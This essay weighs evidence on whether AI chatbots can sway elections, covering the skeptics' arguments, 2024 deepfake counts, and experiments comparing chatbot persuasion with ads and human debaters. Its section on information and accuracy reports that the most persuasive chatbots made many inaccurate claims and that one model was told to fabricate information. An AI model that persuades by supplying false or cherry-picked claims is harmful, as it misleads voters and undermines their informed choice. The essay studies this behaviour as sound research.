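# The case that AI political persuasion poses limited risk to elections

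## The skeptics' case and the warnings it answers

Since 2023, politicians, technology executives and researchers have warned that AI could sway elections by flooding voters with false stories, faking recordings of candidates, or arguing with people one at a time. A smaller group of researchers thinks these fears are overblown. Its most prominent members are Felix Simon, who studies news and technology, Sacha Altay, a psychologist who works on misinformation, and Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that people are less gullible than they seem. They argue that voters are hard to persuade and even harder to reach, and that those who are persuaded soon return to their earlier views.

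The warnings multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether organizations might use language models to predict public opinion and then refine their strategies for influencing voters. Altman replied, "It's one of my areas of greatest concern," according to *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*, published by Hawley's office. Rappler (2023) reported that he also singled out "one-on-one interactive disinformation". Two months later Axios, in *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023), described a "near-certain rise in misinformation". Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians (realistic AI-made images, audio or video) to "an atomic bomb", as Calvet-Bademunt recounts. The Berkeley computer scientist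 Hany Farid wrote in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* that such misinformation would definitely affect the results, but that nobody knew by how much.

Most of these warnings were about false content, but Altman's was also about conversations with AI. Much of the later dispute is about how far evidence on fake content applies to AI that can argue with people.

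### Terms, and the chain from exposure to votes

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text to write messages and hold conversations. A chatbot is an LLM set up for conversation. Researchers study how persuasive these systems are mainly through survey experiments. They recruit participants, usually for pay, randomly assign them to see a message or hold a conversation, and then ask their views. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people in ordinary life, for instance by choosing at random which voters a canvasser visits.

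Both designs measure a persuasive effect, which is the average difference in the outcome between people exposed to persuasion and a control group. Researchers often state this effect in percentage points, which can mislead because the same number can describe different outcomes. A three-point effect could be a small change in people's average agreement with a policy on a 0 to 100 scale, or a change of three voters in every hundred in a candidate's share of the vote.

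Any effect on an election has to pass through a chain:

*net votes gained = people reached × share who engage × effect on vote choice × share of the effect left on election day − votes that opponents' efforts cancel*

In a hypothetical example, a campaign offers a chatbot to one million voters, and 5 percent of them talk to it. The chatbot persuades 2 percent of those who talk to it, and half of those stay persuaded until election day. The campaign gains 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 500 votes, before the other side responds. Because the terms multiply, one small term keeps the total small even if the others are large. But 500 votes can decide a close local race. Campaigns can also gain votes by mobilizing people who already agree with them, in which case the calculation uses the effect on turnout instead of the effect on vote choice.

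### The 2023 argument about misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, challenged three common claims by critics of generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video): that it would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to individuals.

On quantity, the three authors reply that demand limits what people consume. False stories are already abundant online, cost almost nothing to make, and are rarely behind paywalls, yet the average internet user sees very few of them. Most of the consumption comes from a small, very active minority who have low trust in institutions or are strongly partisan, but have no special access to false stories. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that appetite matters more than availability. Attention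 is limited too, so additional false articles compete for the same hours in the day. Cheaper production therefore does little to increase the number of people reached.

This reasoning works best for material that people must choose to open. It applies less directly to chatbots, because someone who consults one for another reason can encounter political persuasion without seeking it.

On quality, Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that propagandists have had Photoshop for decades and often do not use it, because crude fakes and images taken out of context already suffice for an audience that likes the story they support. A more polished message may even be less appealing or seem less authentic. AI can also improve reliable journalism, and they argue that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

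That multiplier follows from how rare misinformation is. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, reviewed studies of online news consumption in the United States and Europe and took 1 to 5 percent as the realistic range for misinformation's share. Reliable news therefore outweighs misinformation by between 19 to 1 and 99 to 1, so a 1 percent gain in its appeal offsets a gain of roughly 20 to 100 percent in the appeal of misinformation. They also simulated 1,000 readers who accept 60 percent of the reliable news they meet and 30 percent of the misinformation. They reported that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point improved the overall balance as much as eliminating belief in misinformation, but their parameters give only a rough match. With misinformation at 5 percent of the news readers see, the two changes improve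 the score by about 0.95 and 1.5 points respectively, and the gains become equal only when misinformation's share falls to about 3 percent.

The underlying prevalence studies mostly classify news by its publisher and leave out people's own posts, group chats and memes. A larger problem for elections is that the multiplier describes the balance of true and false belief across a whole society. A far smaller shift in belief can decide an election, and a campaign can win votes with true statements.

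One form of personalization is microtargeting, the practice of choosing or writing a message to suit the traits of a particular person or small group. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that generative AI makes such messages cheaper to write but not to deliver, so reaching people remains the bottleneck. They add that the evidence for tailored political messages shows small and inconsistent gains. They also argued that LLMs held no direct information about their users, but that argument has held up poorly. By 2025 Simon and Altay themselves described chatbots that remember users' preferences, and experiments in which models guessed people's location and occupation from their Reddit posts.

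The 2023 essay also discusses the "liar's dividend", the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. It grants that the tactic may work, but argues that trust in the speaker matters more than the technology available. In a related case the next year, a claim that photographs of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris event were fabricated went viral. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted that thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures.

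The three authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive news media, and that they cannot rule out larger harm elsewhere. In a footnote, they mention that chatbots might form relationships with people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but they call this possibility "entirely speculative at the moment" and leave it out of their case. Altman had described a similar possibility to the Senate no more than six months earlier.

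### From misinformation to persuasion in general

Two years later, Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, extended the argument to cover both true and false messages. They kept the original three topics and added three: people's growing use of chatbots for information, confusion about what is real, and relationships between humans and AI systems. They limited the claim to broadly democratic countries, reasoning that AI can do little to change an election whose outcome rulers have fixed in advance.

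The wider case rests on research into how people vote. Partisanship often forms early in life and filters what people make of political news, and group identity and material circumstances also matter. Spending in the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion, including $1.35 billion on online campaign advertising through Google and Meta in the presidential race, yet field studies of campaigns find effects at or near zero on general-election choices. Simon and Altay also cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, who were good at spotting false news and, if anything, were too skeptical of true news. Because decades of professional campaigning have changed so few votes, Simon and Altay see little reason to expect a new tool to do much better.

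Past campaigns are most informative about tools like the ones they used, and Simon and Altay accept that LLMs can be persuasive. They cite experiments in which conversations with LLMs reduced belief in conspiracy theories, eased concerns about HPV vaccination and softened prejudice toward undocumented immigrants. But they see several reasons for calm. The models seemed to persuade by supplying facts and specific counterarguments. For example, a chatbot that weakened belief in false conspiracy theories did not weaken belief in real ones, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra program. LLMs also did not necessarily outperform the best existing messages, though newer work such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) disputes this. And the participants were paid to talk to the LLMs. The appeal to facts is only partly reassuring because, as Simon and Altay note, LLMs can cherry-pick,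 and both sides have accurate facts to offer on many election questions.

They also doubt that campaigns will use the technology to its limits. Political organizations rely on habit and instinct, and strategists often override their models' recommendations. After the 2024 election, the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs found that most teams had used AI to draft emails and social posts or to organize events, often because staff lacked the skills for anything more ambitious. That limit applied in 2024, but it will weaken as staff gain experience.

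The 2025 paper devotes a full section to the relationships with AI mentioned in the 2023 footnote. Simon and Altay argue that AI companions could sway elections only if close bonds with them became common and made the systems more persuasive than people. They think only a minority of people form intense attachments to AI, though they expect that minority to grow. To assess whether such bonds would make AI more persuasive, they look at marriages and long-term partnerships. Couples tend to share political views because people pick partners who already agree with them, and there is limited evidence that partners change each other's views afterwards. Simon and Altay therefore question why a chatbot would be able to change someone's political views if a spouse cannot.

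The comparison between AI companions and human partners is useful but incomplete. People choose a partner partly for shared politics, and a partner seldom sets out to win a particular election. But a company could give millions of AI companions the same political leaning. Simon and Altay say they cannot rule out an AI company manipulating users this way, and they rely on regulation, public scrutiny and the prospect of a backlash to restrain it.

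### The record of the 2024 elections

The elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote, were the first large test of the warnings. Simon and Altay gathered counts from several countries and platforms.

| Where | What the counters examined | AI content they found |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen, about 1 percent |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
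| European Union and France | The same, for both elections together | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9 percent deepfakes |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project collected | About 6 percent |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers rated | Less than 1 percent, by Meta's account |

Even the best-known cases look weaker on closer examination. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake recording spread in which the pro-European candidate seemed to commit electoral fraud, and his pro-Russian rival won. Simon and Altay side with researchers who attribute the result to public distrust of institutions and existing support for the winner. In New Hampshire, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice urged up to 20,000 voters to stay home from the primary. PolitiFact's *Not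 the AI election* (2024) reported that the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, and that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. But the same report cites a finding from the researcher Daniel Schiff that deepfakes did seem effective at stirring partisan animosity.

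In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 instances of AI use in a database that the magazine WIRED had compiled on that year's elections. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases, which included parodies, translated speeches and a candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. They estimated that producing each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars, to hire an actor, an editor or a Photoshop expert. They also cite the News Literacy Project's finding that "cheap fakes", which involve no AI, were seven times as common as AI content in US election misinformation.

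Their explanation matches that of the 2023 essay: misinformation succeeds with people who already agree with it, and they do not need it to be well produced. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) proposes instead that influencers and political consultants make their use of AI obvious or promotional because hiding it carries legal and reputational risks, and that social context then determines whether the material spreads. Both explanations fit a quiet 2024, but they lead to different forecasts. Voters' attention will stay scarce, whereas the legal and reputational risks could fall if enforcement weakens or audiences stop minding.

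### Objections and replies

Counts of AI content include only what somebody recognized as such. A reader who identified himself as a WIRED contributor complained, under the version of the essay on Kapoor and Narayanan's own site, that they had drawn a sweeping conclusion from a tiny sample of known cases. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a note that the database may have many gaps, though a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period reached only 133 entries. More AI content may go unrecognized in local races. New York University researchers explain in Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that they built an archive of political AI content partly because news coverage had focused on deepfakes of national politicians.

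Simon and Altay answer that if AI content had swayed large numbers of voters, it would have left traces, such as results far from the polls. This is a fair reply to predictions of catastrophe, but it is weaker against a shift of half a percentage point in vote share, which could decide a close state and still fall within ordinary polling error. Simon and Altay make a similar distinction, writing that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects "but does not exclude more subtle forms of AI influence".

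A second group of critics thinks the skeptics underrate misinformation itself. Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues called the fight against it urgent in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024). The same issue of *Nature* carried a review that found exposure to be low and concentrated. Ecker and colleagues developed their argument in *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2024), contending that misinformation is far from negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions and that it changes important beliefs and behavior. Estimates of its prevalence depend heavily on the definition. Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) puts strictly fabricated news at 1 to 5 percent of news consumption, while the psychologist Sander van der Linden, one of Ecker's co-authors, suggests in the same article that misleading health information may make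 up 20 or 30 percent of what people see in their feeds. At 25 percent, the skeptics' multiplier of 20 to 100 would fall to 3.

In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) agreed that nobody should ignore misinformation but denied that it causes the behavior people blame on it. In their view, polarization and distrust produce both that behavior and the appetite for false claims. In *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) replied that influence runs in both directions and that indirect effects also matter.

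Jennifer Allen, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Pulitzer Center that misleading stories about vaccines changed each reader's intentions less than some outright fake news did, but had a much larger effect overall because many more people saw them. This supports the skeptics' claim that the total effect depends on exposure, and also their critics' claim that counting only outright falsehoods misses much of the material that influences people.

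The objection most relevant to AI persuasion is that the 2024 elections were a poor test of it. Voters saw deepfakes, memes and advertisements, but few had long political conversations with a chatbot trying to change their vote. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost comparison shows the difference between the two. An impersonator can record one robocall for a few hundred dollars, but no campaign can hire a well-informed person to debate each of a million voters for that price. Experiments have since tested such conversations with chatbots. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes one in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a rating scale, which is not a measure of vote share. *How AI is reshaping election information ahead of the 2026 US midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that by August 2026 millions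 of people were using chatbots to find or create election information.

Simon and Altay had already offered a partial answer: they doubted that people would engage with a persuasive chatbot in the same way without being paid. In the survey data they cite, 27 percent of people trusted generative AI for political news and 7 percent used it for that. This argument concerns whether people would engage with such chatbots and doesn't address how persuasive the conversations are.

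Researchers still disagree about the values of the terms in the chain. One is size, or how far a conversation with AI moves opinion compared with older methods. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied this question in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Researchers also disagree about durability, which is how much of a shift survives decay in the days and weeks after exposure, and conversion, which is how much of the remainder becomes votes. Reach is also disputed, meaning the number of voters who will ever spend time with an AI system that is trying to persuade them.

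## How far conversations with AI move opinions

Skeptics say that AI is no more persuasive than the messages campaigns already use, and that tailoring a message to its reader adds little. Several large survey experiments since the spring of 2025 mostly support the claim about tailoring and contradict the claim about existing messages.

### Policy opinions in Britain

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest set of experiments. British adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with one of 19 LLMs and rated it again, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The models argued about 707 policy issues, not about individual politicians. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation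 lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

The researchers ran three such experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected more than 91,000 persuasive conversations.

On average, a conversation moved agreement by 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training, instructions and personal data had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. Among people who initially disagreed with the statement, the average effect was 15.2 points, and the estimate for the most persuasive combination was 26.5.

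A 10-point shift on this scale is a change in a group's average, not the share of people who changed sides. If everyone moved from 20 to 30, the average would rise by 10 points and they would all still disagree. The average would rise just as much if one person in ten moved from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by an LLM instead of talking to one. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5, a difference of about 3 points in each case. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, so most of the effect didn't depend on conversation.

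### Candidates in three countries

Elections are usually about candidates, and many voters already have firm opinions of them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. They rated their preference from 0 (fully for one candidate) to 100 (fully for the other) before and after the conversation, and said how they would vote if the election were held that day.

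The table combines the paper's vote choice results with the sample sizes and scale shifts from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, which Waldron (2026) wrote for Cornell University.

| Election | Participants | Shift among the other candidate's supporters, on the 0 to 100 scale | Gap in stated vote choice, in percentage points of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 2,300 | 3.9 toward Harris, 1.5 toward Trump | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
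| Canada | 1,530 | About 10 | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland | 2,118 | About 10 | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

The last column compares people whose chatbot argued for the candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the opponent, so it combines the effects of two opposing conversations. Opinions changed less from before to after a single conversation. In the US, stated support rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris after a pro-Harris chat and by 1.4 for Trump after a pro-Trump chat. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. The chatbots also made American supporters of each candidate slightly more likely to say they would vote, mainly those who had not been certain they would.

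Lin and colleagues suggest that the US effects were smaller because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics produced shifts of 10 points or more, which fits this explanation. If they are right, a US presidential race is one of the hardest places for a chatbot to change minds, and ballot measures and obscure local races may be easier. But the large effects in Canada and Poland also came from prominent national contests.

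Reviewers raised several doubts in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). One questioned whether a shift of 2 or 3 points on the scale would matter in a real election, and noted that people who agree to talk to a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Another pointed out that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded almost nothing. Two reviewers objected to the scale because a score of 50 could mean that someone likes both candidates, dislikes both or doesn't care. The file also includes a complaint that the researchers ran dozens of statistical tests without correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce.

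In response, Lin and colleagues pointed to the results on vote choice, added statistical corrections and ran the Canadian and Polish experiments. The reviewers were eventually satisfied. But Lin and colleagues could not remove the doubt about who takes part, and acknowledged that people who join survey panels may be easier to persuade than those who don't.

### What tailoring adds

The British experiments tested personalization in three ways. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. They trained others on similar data and nine personal details, such as age and party. They used another model, trained on the same information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, personalization added 0.43 points on average, about a twentieth of the average effect,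 and no method added more than 1 point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to make arguments that would appeal to all voters, and those chatbots were about as persuasive as the ones that personalized their arguments.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored messages nor conversations were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with about 3,700 Americans, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 tried to change each person's mind with a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background, a six-turn argument or a six-turn "motivational interview", which draws out people's own reasons for changing their minds. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the scale.

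Small samples probably don't explain the disagreement, because Argyle and colleagues could have detected a gain as large as the 3 points that conversation added in Britain. A more likely explanation is that their conversations contained little extra material. They checked that the core arguments were similar across versions, and the exchanges lasted a few minutes at most. The motivational interview, which offered no new arguments, was often the least persuasive version. If conversation persuades mainly by giving people more reasons, a short conversation that repeats the arguments of a written message should add little.

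An older study, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, suggests that tailoring may help. People rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to the politicians using them. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that such ratings rarely match measured changes in attitude.

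The evidence against tailoring is also limited, because these experiments gave the models only a few facts about each person, whereas a commercial chatbot may remember months of conversations. Any chatbot also adapts to what the user has just written, even when it knows nothing else about them. In the US election experiment, responding to a person's specific arguments was correlated with larger shifts in opinion, but may not have caused them.

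### Information and accuracy

In Britain, instructions and training mattered more than personal data. The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. One was appealing to the listener's moral values, and the other was deep canvassing, which relies on listening without judgment and exchanging personal stories. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

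Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. In one method, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers without the largest models can therefore also build persuasive AI.

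The more persuasive systems were often less accurate. Across all the British conversations, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78 percent under other instructions to 62 percent. The most persuasive combinations made 22 claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent on average. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior researcher on both December 2025 papers, suspects that a model pushed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts making them up.

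False claims did not seem to make these systems more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This weakens the reassurance that Simon and Altay drew from the role of facts, because a chatbot may persuade by supplying many claims that sound factual, and false ones may move people as readily as true ones. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

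The importance of the facts themselves is less certain. In Canada, a pro-Poilievre chatbot raised people's stated intention to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it not to use facts. One reviewer called that instruction "extremely lobotomizing" because it also banned rationality and critical thinking. The effect may therefore have shrunk because the instruction made the chatbot worse at arguing in general.

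### Chatbots against advertisements

Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift toward Harris from conversations with AI was about four times the effect of ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. But those ads were tested in earlier experiments with different participants, so the comparison is indirect. Lin and colleagues told reviewers that the effects they found were "not that much larger" than those of traditional ads, particularly in the US.

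Direct comparisons initially supported the skeptics. Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video in which a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Each raised the share of people supporting the policy by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the ads won over almost the same share of people, and the ads did slightly better on a five-point agreement scale.

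Newer models reversed this result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in August 2025. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a short video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points and an ad raised it by 5.9. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the ad blank, so the researchers took the ad's effect from the 2025 experiment, where it was 9.7 points, and adjusted it to match their new participants. The chatbots had the larger effect with or without the adjustment.

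Better models may be only part of the reason. In 2025, the researchers had told the chatbots to listen, build rapport and show compassion, and the chatbots typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation. In August 2025, they told the newer chatbots either simply to persuade or to use information. The typical chatbot then wrote 614 words, which gave it more room to argue.

The 2026 paper also complicates the British finding about information. Telling models to use facts and evidence did not make them more persuasive overall, and in a second experiment it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. The most persuasive instructions seem to depend on the model.

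Survey results do not reliably predict votes. One short video ad raised support for a policy by 13.5 points among people paid to watch it, yet field studies find that real campaigns barely change general-election votes. The ratio of the chatbots' effect to the ads' effect is more useful than either number alone, because both were measured under similar artificial conditions. The chatbots were about 1.5 times as persuasive as the ads on immigration, and between 1.4 and 2.3 times as persuasive on the minimum wage, depending on the adjustment.

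### Chatbots against people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes a tougher comparison. British participants discussed one of ten policy positions by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

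| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points on the 0 to 100 scale | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In this case, 48 percent of participants who began by opposing the position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of people.

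After coaching in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, the debaters still lost to it, but they tied with a version that the researchers had limited to human speed and length. That version wrote about 55 words per reply and took about 92 seconds, whereas the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Because speed, length and claims all fell together, it is unclear from the tie which mattered most. But across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and did so better than the number of words.

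The tie suggests that AI wins by supplying more material, not by arguing more skillfully. Campaigns have no reason to slow their chatbots down, but long replies may not suit every setting, such as text messaging. The experiment also put the human persuaders at some disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and the canvassers had to persuade strangers by text. It therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend or a canvasser on the doorstep.

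### What remains of the two claims

Experiments by three research teams largely support the skeptics' claim about personalization, since adding personal details produced little or no extra persuasion. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that could draw on months of conversations with its user.

In text conversations about policy, recent models were more persuasive than campaign ads and every group of people they were compared with, unless researchers slowed the models down and shortened their replies. These results contradict the claim that AI is no more persuasive than existing messages. The evidence on opinions of candidates is less direct, because Lin and colleagues did not test ads alongside their chatbots. A campaign's chatbot might also be less persuasive than a researcher's, because voters would know which side it was on. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces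 persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less successful at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased.

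## Whether shifts in opinion last and become votes

The chatbot experiments measured most opinions within minutes of a conversation. To affect an election, a shift in opinion has to last until people vote and change whether or how they vote. Skeptics doubt that it will, mainly because ordinary campaigning changes few votes.

### Field experiments on ordinary campaigns

The main evidence that campaign contact and advertising change few votes in general elections comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), which pooled 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in US elections. For contact within two months of a general election, the average effect on vote choice was 0.13 percentage points, or about one changed vote for every 800 people contacted. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly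 the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55 percentage points.

Few earlier experiments had measured face-to-face contact precisely, so Kalla and Broockman added nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a group that canvasses door to door. In most of them, voters answered an online survey on many subjects, received a visit from canvassers with either a political message or a placebo, and later answered another survey. With these studies included, the average effect of personal contact close to a general election was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Weak canvassing probably does not explain the small effect, because Working America had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary. The interval still includes gains of a point or more, which would matter in a close race.

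Presidential ads have small effects even when people watch them and answer questions immediately. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 survey experiments run during the 2016 campaign, in which 34,000 Americans watched campaign ads or a car insurance ad. The average campaign ad moved ratings of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The immigration video that Chen, Kalla and Le tested moved opinion far more, so part of the gap between survey experiments and elections may come from asking about policies instead of candidates.

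*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much more advertising than field experiments on campaigning usually do. Over eight months in 2020, the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million on digital ads against Donald Trump in five battleground states, and withheld them from a randomly chosen control group. The average person in the treatment group received 754 ad impressions. In official records, turnout was 0.06 percentage points lower in the treatment group, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The ads seemed to raise turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden and lower it by 0.3 among those who leaned toward Trump. Turnout records do not show how people voted, so the ads could also have changed some votes undetected.

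*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run with Meta, that removed political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Facebook users who kept the ads saw about 23 a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarization or opinions of Trump. But most presidential ads went to the sponsoring party's own supporters, and more were designed to raise donations than to persuade. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether ads can win over undecided voters.

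Its result for vote choice was also less precise. The ads gained a party an estimated 2.0 net votes per 100 of its own supporters who saw them, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. A person who switches candidates counts as two net votes. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that even a very small effect could be worth the money to a campaign, because digital ads are cheap.

### Why voters are hard to move, and the exceptions

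Kalla and Broockman attribute the minimal effects to party loyalty and to what voters already know. Most Americans can choose a candidate who shares their views by following their party's label. By the last weeks of a general election, they have also heard both sides' main arguments in the news and kept what they wanted, so another mailer adds little. Replies from opponents do not explain the result, because the experiments assigned individuals at random and an opposing campaign could not aim its reply only at the treatment group.

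If this explanation is right, campaigns should have larger effects where voters have no party label to follow. The average effect in ballot measure campaigns was 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. The estimate for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but its interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4.

Campaigns can also persuade voters in general elections when a candidate holds an unpopular position and they find the voters who would object to it. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many of them did not know that the Republican incumbent often disagreed with them, and the mailers moved their vote by 3.9 points. Working America used early experiments to learn which voters responded to its canvassers. Kalla and Broockman report in *What Campaigns Need to Know* (2017) that in one state this produced an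 extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. They warn elsewhere that such exceptions close to election day could be statistical flukes.

Finding these voters was expensive, partly because most people do not answer surveys. A chatbot could save a campaign one step by learning a voter's concerns and responding to them in the same conversation, but the voter would still have to agree to talk.

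A French experiment produced larger effects on actual votes. Pons (2018), in *Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?*, studied François Hollande's 2012 presidential campaign, whose volunteers knocked on five million doors. Pons randomly assigned precincts to receive visits or not, then compared their official vote shares. In precincts assigned to canvassers, Hollande's share rose by 3.24 percentage points in the first round and 2.75 in the second, according to *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Turnout did not change.

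Those figures come from the 791 territories where canvassers followed the random assignment. Across all 3,260 territories, Pons found no significant effect. The comparison within the 791 is still fair, but local branches that followed instructions may have canvassed better than the rest. The Journalist's Resource notes that Pons was one of the campaign's three national field directors, which made the experiment possible but also gave him a stake in its success.

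The French result suggests that minimal effects may be partly specific to American general elections. Door-to-door canvassing was rare in France, and broadcasters had to give the candidates equal coverage, so a visit may have stood out more. Many voters also decide late. In 62 elections across 10 countries, 17 to 29 percent of voters made up their minds in the final two months (Le Pennec and Pons, 2019, *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*).

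### Whether this applies to conversations with AI

Canvassing seems a better guide to the effect of a nine-minute conversation than a mailer or a 30-second ad, because canvassers also talk with voters. Working America's canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and explained how the candidates compared on it, but close to the 2016 election they changed few votes on average. Interaction alone is therefore not enough to produce more than minimal effects.

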